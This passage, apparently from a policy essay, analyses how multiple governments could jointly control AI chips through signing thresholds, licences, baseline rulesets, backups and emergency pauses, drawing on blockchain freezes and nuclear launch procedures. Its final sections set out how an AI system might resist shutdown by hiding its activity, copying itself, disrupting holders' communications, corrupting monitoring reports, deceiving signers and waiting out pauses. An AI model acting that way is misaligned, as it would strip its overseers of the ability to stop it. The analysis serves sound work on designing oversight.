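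This does nothing about a chip that never received the new version. C could report that 5,000 chips were lost in transit, install them in a secret data centre, and run them on the extended rules. Inspectors would get no proof from those chips, but that wouldn't expose the false report, because they would get none from chips that were really lost either.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to enforce updates that works even on chips nobody can find. Each chip would regularly need a new licence that sets the oldest firmware version it may run. If the minimum is version 12, a chip running version 11 stops until its owner updates it. C must not be able to issue these licences alone, because it could then allow its own chips to keep running version 11.

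A chip with a three-month licence could run under the old rules for up to three months after the rules change. Shorter licences reduce that delay but make more work for owners. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which carry data in only one direction, so that frequent licences can come in but nothing can leak out. Data diodes would work with a guarantee processor that has a clock, but not with Petrie's security blocks, which have to send out a new random number for every licence.

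Another remedy is to keep each approver's key in the kind of device already described, which numbers its signatures and refuses to approve conflicting versions. If C had secretly extended the old rules to December 31, its device couldn't then sign a new ruleset that starts on July 1, and A and B would notice the missing signature. If C's known signatures skip from number 10 to number 12, the others can also ask what number 11 was.

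This works only if the device holds the only usable copy of the key. If C has a second device with the same key and its counter also at 10, it can sign the new ruleset on one and the secret extension on the other, both as number 11. C also has the device on its own territory and could spend years attacking it. The approvers would also need an exception for emergencies, because replacing a faulty ruleset before it expires means signing two versions for the same dates.

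### Locking, running on or falling back

Full lockdown is the simplest response to an expired ruleset and the hardest for an owner to exploit. It also does the most damage to honest users, so it gives a bloc that refuses to sign the most leverage over everyone else.

If chips instead keep running under the old rules, a refusal doesn't cut off anyone's service. But a bloc that likes the old rules can keep them in place by doing nothing, and chips in a secret data centre can run under them indefinitely.

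Slowing the chips is a compromise. As Ma, Forzani and colleagues point out, a company with throttled hardware must either accept slower output or switch to a weaker model to maintain its speed. Its customers would still have some service, but a dangerous model could also keep running, though more slowly.

A baseline ruleset, the permanent list of allowed computations, would distinguish between kinds of work. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of entry:

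- **Small computations.** The chip may run anything if its guarantee processor can confirm that it belongs to a small cluster with a slow outside connection. The slow connection stops an owner from joining many small clusters into a large one.
- **Approved computations.** The chip may run specific work that an authority has signed as safe, such as a common scientific simulation, or a particular AI model with particular safeguards.

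Aarne and Petrie would set the cluster limit at roughly the computing power that criminals could get anyway, for instance from consumer chips. Some small computations may be dangerous, but blocking them on AI chips would achieve little if the same people could run them elsewhere.

In the three-bloc dispute, a baseline would mean that C's large training runs stop on July 1 while a hospital's approved model keeps working.

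### The baseline as a bill of rights

Petrie and colleagues, like Aarne and Petrie, compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it guarantees some uses of a chip that no later authority can take away. For example, the approvers couldn't ban small AI models everywhere. The baseline would also make deadlock less harmful. Aarne and Petrie think extensions might be unnecessary if the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research and development. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips that run finished models could operate under the baseline all the time, and only developers would need to apply for licences.

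But a permission that nobody can revoke also prevents the holders from acting when they have a good reason to. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not understand a model's dangers until long after its release. If an authority had permanently approved such a model, the holders couldn't stop it with an order that respected the baseline. It also matters who can grant approval, because a state that could approve its own workloads could exempt a project from the international rules.

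The baseline would be hard to build because the guarantee processor has to establish how many chips are working together and how much data can leave the cluster. Mistakes in the baseline would also be hard to correct. If engineers issued a fix for a loophole, an owner who wanted the loophole could refuse the fix, let the current rules expire, and drop to the flawed baseline. Petrie and Aarne consider this a major downside of any guaranteed fallback.

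They also see no simple way to choose how much to allow. A generous baseline leaves the holders with little control, and a very strict one is almost a lockdown. The right level would also change over time. Suppose the baseline allows a tenth of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. After a little over three years, the baseline would be enough to train the model. The halving rate is invented, but a permanent limit would eventually become too generous at any rate of progress.

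### Rules that can only loosen

Owners would have less to fear from future rules if those rules could never be stricter than the present ones, an arrangement Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. The easiest way to build one is to drop the expiry dates and let owners choose which updates to install, since they would ignore any that tightened the rules. Nobody could then use an update to make chips start reporting on their owners, and a deadlock would leave every chip running as before.

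A ratchet makes the most sense if the rules start very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. Governments might ban every computation above a moderate size, then add exceptions for types of work that proved safe. The restricted chips could go first to data centres that run approved models. After a pause in frontier research, developers could gradually move to these chips too.

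If the rules start out permissive, however, the approvers can't tighten them when new evidence of danger appears. Even if the rules start out strict, better algorithms could make computations below the limit dangerous. The approvers also can't add a new kind of control, such as licences, or force owners to repair a security flaw. The approvers would have some indirect influence, because developers' chips could be set to share advanced models only with chips that prove they run recent firmware. Owners who wanted the newest models would then have to update their firmware.

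Instead of a full ratchet, the approvers could forbid particular kinds of future rule. They could promise that no later ruleset will set the training limit below a certain number of operations, and a chip could check whether each new ruleset keeps that promise. A chip couldn't check a promise that no ruleset will put a particular state at a disadvantage, because a limit on one type of processor could fall almost entirely on that state without naming it.

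### The case for a universal veto

Aarne and Petrie also describe an argument for letting any major party halt AI development. AI could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival, so perhaps development should continue only while every major party consents. On this view, every extension should need signatures from all three blocs, and C's training runs should stop if A is not convinced they are safe.

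The argument is stronger if the veto covers only the chips used to develop AI. Chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, could have a baseline level of operation that rules out research. A's refusal would then stop C's training runs without shutting down the chips its hospitals use.

But a bloc with a veto could also demand unrelated concessions each time the rules expire, especially if it is far behind in AI and would lose little from a halt. A bloc that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and halt only its rivals. The line between research and use is also hard to enforce, because a finished model can write code and run experiments for the next one. "All major parties" means only the three blocs that approve, so a country outside them would have no more say than before.

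Petrie and colleagues describe an alternative, binding commitments, in which no bloc can lock another's chips. Each bloc sets its own chips to follow agreed rules for a fixed period, and can't release them early. Suppose the period is a year and everyone has promised to renew three months before it ends. If C doesn't renew, A and B have three months to respond before C's chips are free of the rules. To avoid the risk of going first, the blocs could take turns committing a few chips at a time. Under this arrangement, the blocs can't stop one that is determined to leave, but nobody can use a refusal as blackmail.

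### Lost keys

A holder can also block a command by accident. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an association of academic cryptographers, had to cancel the result of its online election because one of three trustees had lost their key. The count needed all three keys, so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome. According to heise online's *WTF*, the lost key undid a month of voting for seven posts. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to hold the election again with a 2-of-3 rule.

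The new rule no longer protects against two colluding trustees, but it is much more reliable. If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 requirement would fail about 14% of the time and a 2-of-3 requirement about 0.7%.

The association could vote again, but losing the keys that control the chips may be irreversible. If three of five holders lose their keys under a 3-of-5 rule, the other two can never sign a valid command. Chips that run until they receive a stop order can then no longer be shut down this way, while chips that need signed licences to keep running will all stop for good.

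Rules that need every approver's signature are even more fragile. If C lost its only key, A and B could never pass another ruleset, not even one that gave C a new key. The rules could let two blocs replace a third's lost key, but then A and B might falsely claim that C had lost its key and install one they controlled. C could instead keep a reserve key that can only approve a replacement for its main key. The chips would have to recognize the reserve key from the start.

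The internet's root key doesn't need this precaution because it can be replaced. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff who lose both the key and its backup create a new key in another hardware security module, film the process and publish the public half. The operators of the internet's name servers can then decide to trust it. Chip owners can't be free to choose which key their chips trust, because an owner who could install a new public key could issue their own licences.

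### Backups and second routes to a key

Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different parts of the world. A backup protects against fire and carelessness, but it also gives a thief another copy to steal. Whether the protection is worth that risk depends heavily on the threshold.

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing its key and a 10% chance of having it captured. If each holder keeps a second copy with the same, independent risks, its chance of losing both copies is only 0.25%, but the chance that an attacker captures at least one rises to 19%.

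| | 3-of-5, one copy each | 3-of-5, two copies each | 5-of-5, one copy each | 5-of-5, two copies each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few keys survive | 0.12% | Under 0.0001% | 23% | 1.2% |
| Attacker captures enough keys | 0.86% | 5.1% | 0.001% | 0.025% |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the two spare holders already serve as backups, so extra copies of the keys remove only a small risk and make capture about six times as likely. Under the 5-of-5 rule, extra copies are well worth having because losing one key makes authorization impossible. Protecting the copies better would also help. If an attacker had only a 1% chance of capturing each second copy, the risk of capture under the 3-of-5 rule would rise to just 1.1%.

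IANA keeps two encrypted backup copies of the root key at each of its two sites, and seven outsiders share the decryption key. A speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) stressed that these outsiders don't have the backup itself. Stealing the root key from a backup would therefore take both one of IANA's copies and five of the seven outsiders.

Restoring the key takes more outsiders than the three needed for ordinary signing. A chip scheme should do the same. If four holders must sign a new ruleset but two officials can restore all the keys from backup, those two officials can sign a ruleset by themselves.

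If the backup's decryption key is split into shares, those shares can be lost too. *DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) notes that a backup that needs M of N shares is useless once more than N − M are gone, a particular problem for small teams. Under IANA's 5-of-7 rule, losing three shares is enough. A state that divided its key among a few senior officials could lose too many shares in one change of government.

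Restoring a lost signing device from a backup can also defeat the protection against conflicting signatures, because the restored device might have an old counter and no record of what the lost one signed. Before using it, the holder should load the latest public record of signatures and have the other holders witness the restart.

### When messages can't get through

A communications outage is easier to plan for than lost keys, because the keys still exist. *Resourced Authority* recommends that nothing a chip needs while running a model should depend on live contact with the authority. A chip with a valid licence or ruleset can then keep working through a short outage, but an outage that lasts beyond the expiry of the licence or ruleset is harder to handle.

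The holders could prepare for this by signing an extension in advance and keeping it sealed. IANA did something similar during the pandemic. Its signatures normally can't expire more than 180 days in the future, but if staff fear they won't be able to meet, they can make signatures that expire later and hold them back, as long as both IANA and Verisign agree.

A sealed extension for chips would be riskier, because anyone who got hold of it could use it to keep old rules in force. The holders can limit the damage by making it valid only for a stated two-week period and a named list of data centres. They could put hospitals and power companies first on that list and leave off sites that train frontier models.

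## Stopping chips quickly without giving one party the switch

A chip that can run through a two-week outage can also run for two weeks after the holders decide to stop it. If an AI system is already doing damage, five steps determine how long it continues:

1. Somebody detects the problem.
2. Somebody verifies it, gathers the evidence and drafts a stop order.
3. The holders check the order, and k of them sign it.
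4. The order reaches the chips.
5. The chips act on it.

The threshold affects only the wait for signatures. Chips can act almost at once. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, a chip settled at its lower speed in less than 60 microseconds. Detection can take longer than all the other steps combined. Sky Mavis took six days to notice the Ronin theft, and a lower threshold wouldn't have shortened that delay.

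### Waiting for enough signatures

Suppose five holders each take 30 minutes on average to check and sign an order. Their response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so most holders answer fairly quickly, a few take hours, and one who hasn't answered yet still needs another 30 minutes on average.

With all five working at once, the first signature arrives after an average of 30/5, or 6 minutes. Four holders are then still working, so the next signature takes another 30/4 minutes, and the one after that another 30/3. The expected wait for three signatures is:

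30 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 23.5 minutes

| Signatures required | Expected wait | Chance of waiting more than an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 6 minutes | Under 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 23.5 minutes | 2% |
| 4 of 5 | 38.5 minutes | 14% |
| 5 of 5 | 68.5 minutes | 52% |

Requiring three signatures instead of one adds about 17 minutes, and requiring five adds another 45 because the process then has to wait for the slowest signer.

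Real holders wouldn't respond independently. If all five are waiting for the same intelligence report, they will all sign soon after it arrives, and the threshold will hardly matter. Most of them will be slow if the alarm comes at night in their capitals. The 30-minute average is also invented, and governments that disagree about the evidence could take days.

### Licence length can matter more than the threshold

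Suppose the chips run on 24-hour licences that nobody can revoke early. If the holders decide to stop the chips at a random point in the licence period, waiting for the licences to run out adds 12 hours on average and 24 at worst. Requiring all five signatures instead of one added only 62.5 minutes, so the licence length may deserve more of a designer's attention than the threshold.

Dalrymple wants a guarantee processor to accept new rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that the holders could use it in an AI catastrophe. Petrie's licences would last for days, and the firmware in Aarne and Petrie's example would last for three months. If nothing else could stop the chips, those intervals would add very different delays:

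| Time between required approvals | Average added delay | Longest added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 3 days |
| 3 months | About 6 weeks | 3 months |

The ten-minute figure holds only if a chip stops when an update fails to arrive. If chips can merely receive updates that often, an owner can block the signal and keep the old rules. A chip that needs the holders' approval every ten minutes needs 52,560 approvals a year. If there are five holders and each misses 5% of them, a 3-of-5 rule would halt the chips about 61 times a year. Servers giving the approvals would miss far fewer than people would. A chip could also tolerate five missed updates and stop at the sixth, which would raise the longest delay to an hour.

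Petrie's security blocks complicate the calculation because they count operations instead of hours. A 24-hour licence covers 24 hours of work at full speed, however long the chip takes to do it. An owner who expected a shutdown could license some spare chips, leave them switched on but idle, and run each one at full speed for 24 hours after the holders stopped signing.

If the chips also obey stop orders, licence length matters only for chips that the orders can't reach. But the owners of those chips probably have the most to hide.

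### How quickly groups have stopped blockchains

Nobody has timed several governments stopping an AI chip. Blockchains offer the best available record of groups taking emergency action with keys. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, selected 52 emergency interventions for which they could verify the timing, and measured the time from detection to the pause or freeze. It depended on who had to act:

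- Fixed groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes, in 38 cases.
- Councils with a defined emergency mandate took about 60 to 90 minutes, in nine cases.
- Votes of a whole community took days to weeks, in five cases.

Some of the key-holder cases needed only one key, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra signatures. Response times are measured from detection. The fastest groups weren't the most successful at containing losses. Key holders contained 38% of losses on average and councils 54%, though with only nine council cases the difference may not mean much.

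Three larger cases show where the time went.

On October 6, 2022, an attacker exploited a bridge to create 2 million BNB, the currency of BNB Chain, worth about $566 million. Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained* puts the first withdrawal at 18:26 UTC and another of the same size at 20:43. BNB Chain announced a halt about three hours after the attack began. By then the attacker had moved about $137 million to other blockchains.

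Operators called validators run the computers that process a blockchain's transactions. BNB Chain had 26 active validators in different time zones, and BNB Chain (2022) said its staff contacted them "one by one", which delayed the halt. The chain had no stop command for them to sign. A halt within two hours would have prevented the attacker's later withdrawal. The halt also stopped everyone else's transactions until about 06:40 the next morning, when validators had installed a repair, according to CoinDesk's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022).

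In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Cetus disabled the affected pools within 30 minutes, but the attacker had already taken the money. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reports that within an hour and 20 minutes Sui's validators began voting to reject transactions from the attacker's accounts, though other reports put this an hour later. Once validators with more than 33% of the total stake (the currency that backs their votes) had joined, the attacker could no longer move about $162 million. The attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to another blockchain.

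A third of the stake was enough to stop the thief because Sui needs more than two-thirds to approve a transaction. The validators withheld approval, just as chip holders would by refusing to sign a licence. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* describes the mechanism as a configuration file change that needed no formal vote.

Taking the frozen money back from the thief required much broader agreement. The Sui Foundation organized a vote that had to stay open for at least two days and could last up to seven. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The resulting upgrade allowed only two transactions, both specified in advance. A minority could therefore freeze the money quickly, but the slower decision about what to do with it needed a majority. An emergency pause for chips should work in a similar way.

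The slowest of the three cases involved the group best prepared to act. After the KelpDAO theft on Saturday, April 18, 2026, some of the stolen money sat on a blockchain called Arbitrum, whose Security Council has standing emergency powers. Nine of the council's 12 members must sign, according to a comment under its announcement. The council froze about $71 million two or three days after the theft (published dates differ). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says that contributors prepared the transaction and the council verified it before signing. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* adds that law enforcement had given the council information about the attacker's identity.

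Collecting nine signatures probably took little of that time. The council also had to decide whether to act and work out how. Its members temporarily installed code that could impersonate any account, used it once to move the thief's money, and restored the original code in the same operation. Commenters asked what would stop the council from using such a broad power again. A chip scheme should have a narrow emergency command ready, so that nobody has to improvise one from a power to rewrite all the code.

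None of these groups had to decide whether to shut down one of its own members. They also faced thefts that anyone could see on a public ledger, whereas evidence that an AI system is out of control might be secret, technical and disputed.

### What nuclear launch procedures show about speed

Nuclear forces have long had to act quickly while guarding against a rogue individual. Since the early 1960s the United States has fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle a weapon or carry out a launch alone.

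The Minuteman missile force also uses a threshold. Five underground control centres share a squadron of 50 missiles. Each centre has a crew of two who must turn their keys together. Commands from any two centres launch the missiles, so the other three crews can't block a launch by refusing. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, estimated that missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after a presidential order.

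That is fast for a 2-of-5 rule, but the crews only check that the order is authentic and then carry it out. The president decides whether a launch is justified and doesn't need anyone else's consent. Chip holders who only had to confirm that an order was genuine could also sign within minutes. They would protect against forgery but wouldn't provide any check on the person who gave the order.

Some other nuclear states involve more people in the decision to launch. Pakistan assigns it to a committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a communications briefcase, and outside experts disagree about whether a launch needs more than one of them. No country has launched a nuclear weapon under such rules, so nobody knows how long a real decision would take.

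A lock can also lose its value if its operators fear delay. Blair said that for years the Air Force set the Minuteman launch code to eight zeros so that it couldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Chip holders who worried about missing an emergency would have the same reason to leave a module unlocked or lend someone their credentials.

### Designing an emergency pause

An emergency pause is a short stop that a few holders can trigger and that ends by itself unless more of them confirm it. The threshold for starting it is low, so the protection against abuse has to come from elsewhere. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organizations that run on blockchains, describes an emergency power by eight properties: who may act, what they may do, the conditions, the number of signers, the duration, how others can revoke it, the record it leaves and the review afterwards.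 A pause with seven holders could fill in these properties, with two more for eligible chips and repeats, like this:

| Property | Setting |
|---|---|
| Who may start it | Any two of seven holders, from different governments |
| What they may do | Stop or slow the eligible chips at a named site, but not change rules or keys |
| Eligible chips | Chips on a register for AI training and research, which five holders must approve |
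| Grounds | Evidence that an AI system is copying itself, evading its monitors or attacking outside systems |
| Duration | Six hours |
| Ending it early | Any four of seven |
| Extending it | Any five of seven, for up to seven days at a time |
| Repeats | A holder whose pause lapses can't pause the same chips again for 30 days |
| Record | The holders publish the order and the signers' names within an hour |
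| Review | The two signers explain their evidence to the others within two weeks |

Unlike Petrie's security blocks, a guarantee processor could enforce the thresholds, times and repeat limit if it had a reliable clock and a record that the owner couldn't erase.

Naming a site makes an order precise but doesn't limit the total damage, because two holders could sign a separate order for every site on the same day. Each chip receives only its own orders, so it can't detect the others. The register limits the damage the holders can do, so chips that serve hospitals or power companies should stay off it, as should chips that run the tools for monitoring AI systems.

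The repeat limit applies to holders rather than to chips, so if two corrupt holders reach it, the other five can still start a pause. If each chip instead accepted only one lapsed pause a month, those two could use it up and leave nobody able to pause the chip in a real emergency.

The pause could also cover changes to the chips' firmware. As *Systematizing DAO Governance* points out, a waiting period helps only if someone has the authority to act before the change takes effect. Two holders could have the power to delay an update by six hours while the others reviewed it.

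### Testing the pause

Suppose first that a monitoring tool wrongly reports that a model is copying itself out of a data centre. Two holders sign, and 50,000 chips stop. An hour later, engineers find the mistake. Any four holders can then end the pause; otherwise, the chips restart six hours after they stopped. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a six-hour pause would waste $900,000 of computing, plus any work the owner hadn't saved. Because the pause expires on its own, nobody has to persuade a reluctant government to lift it.

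An attacker who captures two holders can start a pause but needs five to extend it. If each of the seven holders has a 10% chance of capture, as in the earlier example, the attacker has a 15% chance of controlling at least two and about a 0.02% chance of controlling five. With two holders captured, each eligible chip would lose at most six hours in every 30 days, or less than 1% of its time. That would come to about 73 hours a year if nobody removed the two holders.

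Removing two captured holders could be difficult. Blocking a 2-of-7 pause takes six refusals, so under the earlier rule for changing holders, replacing a holder should require six approvals. The two captured holders could then veto their own removal. If five approvals were enough, the honest holders could remove them, but any five holders who disliked the pause could also abolish it by replacing the other two with allies.

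In a real emergency, if each holder takes an average of 30 minutes to sign, two signatures take an average of 9.3 minutes and five take 32.8, so the pause saves only 23.5 minutes. The pause is much more useful if holders need longer to examine the evidence. If each averages three hours, two signatures take about 56 minutes and five take three hours and 17 minutes, so the pause saves almost two and a half hours.

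But the holders then have to confirm the pause before it ends. If each starts reviewing the evidence when the pause begins and takes three hours on average, at least five will sign within six hours about 94% of the time. If each averages six hours, the chance falls to 49%, and without five signatures a dangerous system restarts when the pause ends. A 24-hour pause would almost always be long enough, but each false alarm could stop chips for four times as long, and a captured pair could keep a chip stopped about 3% of the time.

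The 5-of-7 rule for extensions can also fail in a real emergency if two holders have been captured, because all five honest holders must then sign. If each is reachable and willing with probability 0.9, all five will sign 59% of the time. Requiring only four signatures would raise this to 92%, but four allied states could then keep the chips off for as long as they liked.

Whether a faster stop is worth the false alarms depends on how quickly the danger does harm. Elem and Talmon express the cost of an emergency power as:

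expected cost = standing cost + sum over possible incidents of [probability × (time to act × damage per hour + disruption)]

The standing cost is the loss of trust that comes from having the power, even if nobody uses it. Suppose one real emergency occurs every ten years and does $100 million of damage an hour. Saving 23.5 minutes is then worth about $3.9 million a year, and two false alarms a year cost $1.8 million. The pause is worth having if its standing cost is less than the difference, about $2.1 million a year. At $10 million an hour, the time saved wouldn't justify the pause, because it would be worth less than the false alarms cost. Elem and Talmon treat the terms as aids to thinking, because nobody can measure most of them well.

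### Pauses that end too soon and powers that never end

Each pause should have an expiry date, but designers should be careful about putting one on the power to pause. Balancer, a trading platform, had built some of its pools so that nobody could pause them after a fixed period. Elem and Talmon report that when an attacker struck in November 2025, the team could pause newer pools, but the attack succeeded in older ones that could no longer be paused. They recommend that such a power end only after specific evidence that the system is safe.

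The opposite danger is that extensions become routine. Israel has repeatedly renewed a general state of emergency that dates from 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. Five holders could likewise extend a pause every week until it was no longer treated as temporary. Requiring them to publish new evidence with each extension would make this harder to do quietly. The team behind StakeWise, another blockchain project, went further and started a vote to give up its emergency powers after using them to recover $20.7 million.

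Narrow pauses also leave gaps. In the Balancer attack, Sonic Labs froze suspected accounts on its own blockchain within two hours, but 78.5% of the money escaped because the attacker had signed permissions that let an unfrozen account move it. For chips, the equivalent gap is a copy of the AI system at a site that the order doesn't name. But on average, narrow actions in Elem and Talmon's sample contained slightly more of the losses than broad ones, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 114.

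### Deputies on call

Having more people ready to sign is the simplest way to shorten the wait. If each holder gives three deputies access to its key, and each deputy independently takes an average of 30 minutes to sign, the quickest of the three takes an average of 10. The expected wait for a 3-of-5 stop order then falls from 23.5 minutes to 7.8.

Each deputy is also another person an attacker could bribe or threaten. If an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing any given deputy, the chance of capturing at least one of a holder's three is 27%. The chance of capturing enough keys for a 3-of-5 order then rises from 0.9% to 12.7%, a large added risk for a gain of 16 minutes. Deputies should therefore have a separate key that can only sign pauses. The holder's senior officials would keep the key for extensions and full stop orders.

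### Orders signed in advance

Holders could avoid the wait by signing a conditional order before the emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. These would be modeled on stock-market trading halts and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. The paper distinguishes these accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately resists, which need planned escalation by people with the authority to order it.

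Shutdown orders signed in advance work best when the chip can check the condition itself. A guarantee processor could stop a computation that exceeds an agreed size, or stop when it loses contact with a required monitor, but it can't tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. If an order takes effect when a named laboratory reports a dangerous result, that laboratory alone controls whether the chips stop, however many governments signed the order. To prevent this, the signers could require matching reports from two of three monitors that use different equipment and answer to different governments.

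An advance order also needs the weekly random number suggested earlier as a defence against saved signatures, so the holders would have to renew it every week. They could reconsider the condition each time, but they might also sign without reading it.

### Cutting the power

A data centre's operator can already stop its chips without any signatures by switching off the electricity, including the batteries and backup generators. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward when an AI system is confined to data centres. It rates data-centre controls as ready to use, while controls built into the hardware still lack working prototypes.

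The host government can also order a power cut, or send police to make one. It can therefore disable chips on its own territory even if the signing keys are split among five states. The split only limits what governments can do to chips in other countries. But a power cut is useless against a site whose host government wants the project to continue.

Power cuts and licences work well together because even a brief interruption erases the allowance left in Petrie's security blocks. One duty officer at the site could stop the machines within minutes, but restarting them would require a collective decision. The officer could abuse this power, but only against one site, and the holders could issue new licences as soon as they noticed.

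Barnett and colleagues list switching off the wider electricity grid as a subject for research, in case an AI system spreads to large numbers of ordinary computers. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down such a system. Gruetzemacher puts a grid shutdown in the most severe class of responses because losing power could kill people who depend on life-support equipment. A key scheme for AI chips would help little by that stage, since most of the computers involved would have no gate to receive the order.

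### When the AI system interferes with the signers

An AI system might also interfere while the holders are deciding whether to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the usual argument for an off switch depends on people being able to recognize the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. A capable system might undermine each of these conditions. It could conceal what it was doing, copy itself to other sites, or make itself hard to switch off by taking on work that hospitals need.

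An AI system could also cut the holders off from each other. Suppose it disrupts communications so badly that each of seven holders has only an independent 50% chance of getting a signature through. A pause that needs two signatures would still succeed 94% of the time, while a stop order that needs five would succeed 23% of the time. The low threshold protects much better against disruption because the AI system would have to silence six holders to block the pause, but only three to block the stop order.

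The arrangement is weaker against deception. An AI system trying to disable a rival system, or the chips its opponents use to study it, would need to fool only two holders into starting a pause. The six-hour limit and the register keep the damage small as long as the defenders' chips aren't on the register.

Deception could also prevent a needed stop. If all seven holders rely on one monitoring service, an AI system that corrupts the service's reports can hide the danger from all of them, whatever the threshold. At least some holders need evidence that doesn't pass through the suspect system or its network, such as readings from a separate electricity meter or a phone call from an inspector inside the building. If holders use AI models to assess the evidence, none of those models should be a copy of the suspect system.

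Software can imitate voices, so a voice on the telephone is poor proof of identity. Reading a digest aloud works in the root-key ceremony because the participants can see each other. Holders in different capitals could carry printed cards of secret codes, as American presidents do, and replace them regularly and never store the codes on a computer.

Chips can also be designed to stop after an hour without a newly signed message, so that an AI system that cuts the network shuts itself down. The system would then do best to keep the messages coming. Automated signing servers would help it, because they would go on approving the chips while the officials in charge were cut off or misled. Each server should therefore stop signing unless a person confirms over a separate channel, perhaps every 12 hours, that the approvals should continue. If the AI system isolates the officials but leaves the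 servers running, the chips could still run for up to 12 hours beyond the one-hour limit. An ordinary network failure of more than an hour would also stop an honest data centre.

An AI system can remain dangerous after the chips stop. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices or use persuasion to resist removal, and that lifting the restrictions before removing the threat would bring back the original danger. A pause that ends automatically suits an accident, but a system that understands the rules can wait out the six hours. Even if the holders extend the pause, the system needs only three of the seven to refuse another extension for the pause to end.

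If an AI system deliberately resists a pause, then once five holders have confirmed the pause, the chips could stay off by default until five sign an order to restart them. The AI system would then have to win over five holders instead of three. But any three holders could keep the chips off indefinitely, so a state should agree to this only if it would accept that outcome for its own data centres.
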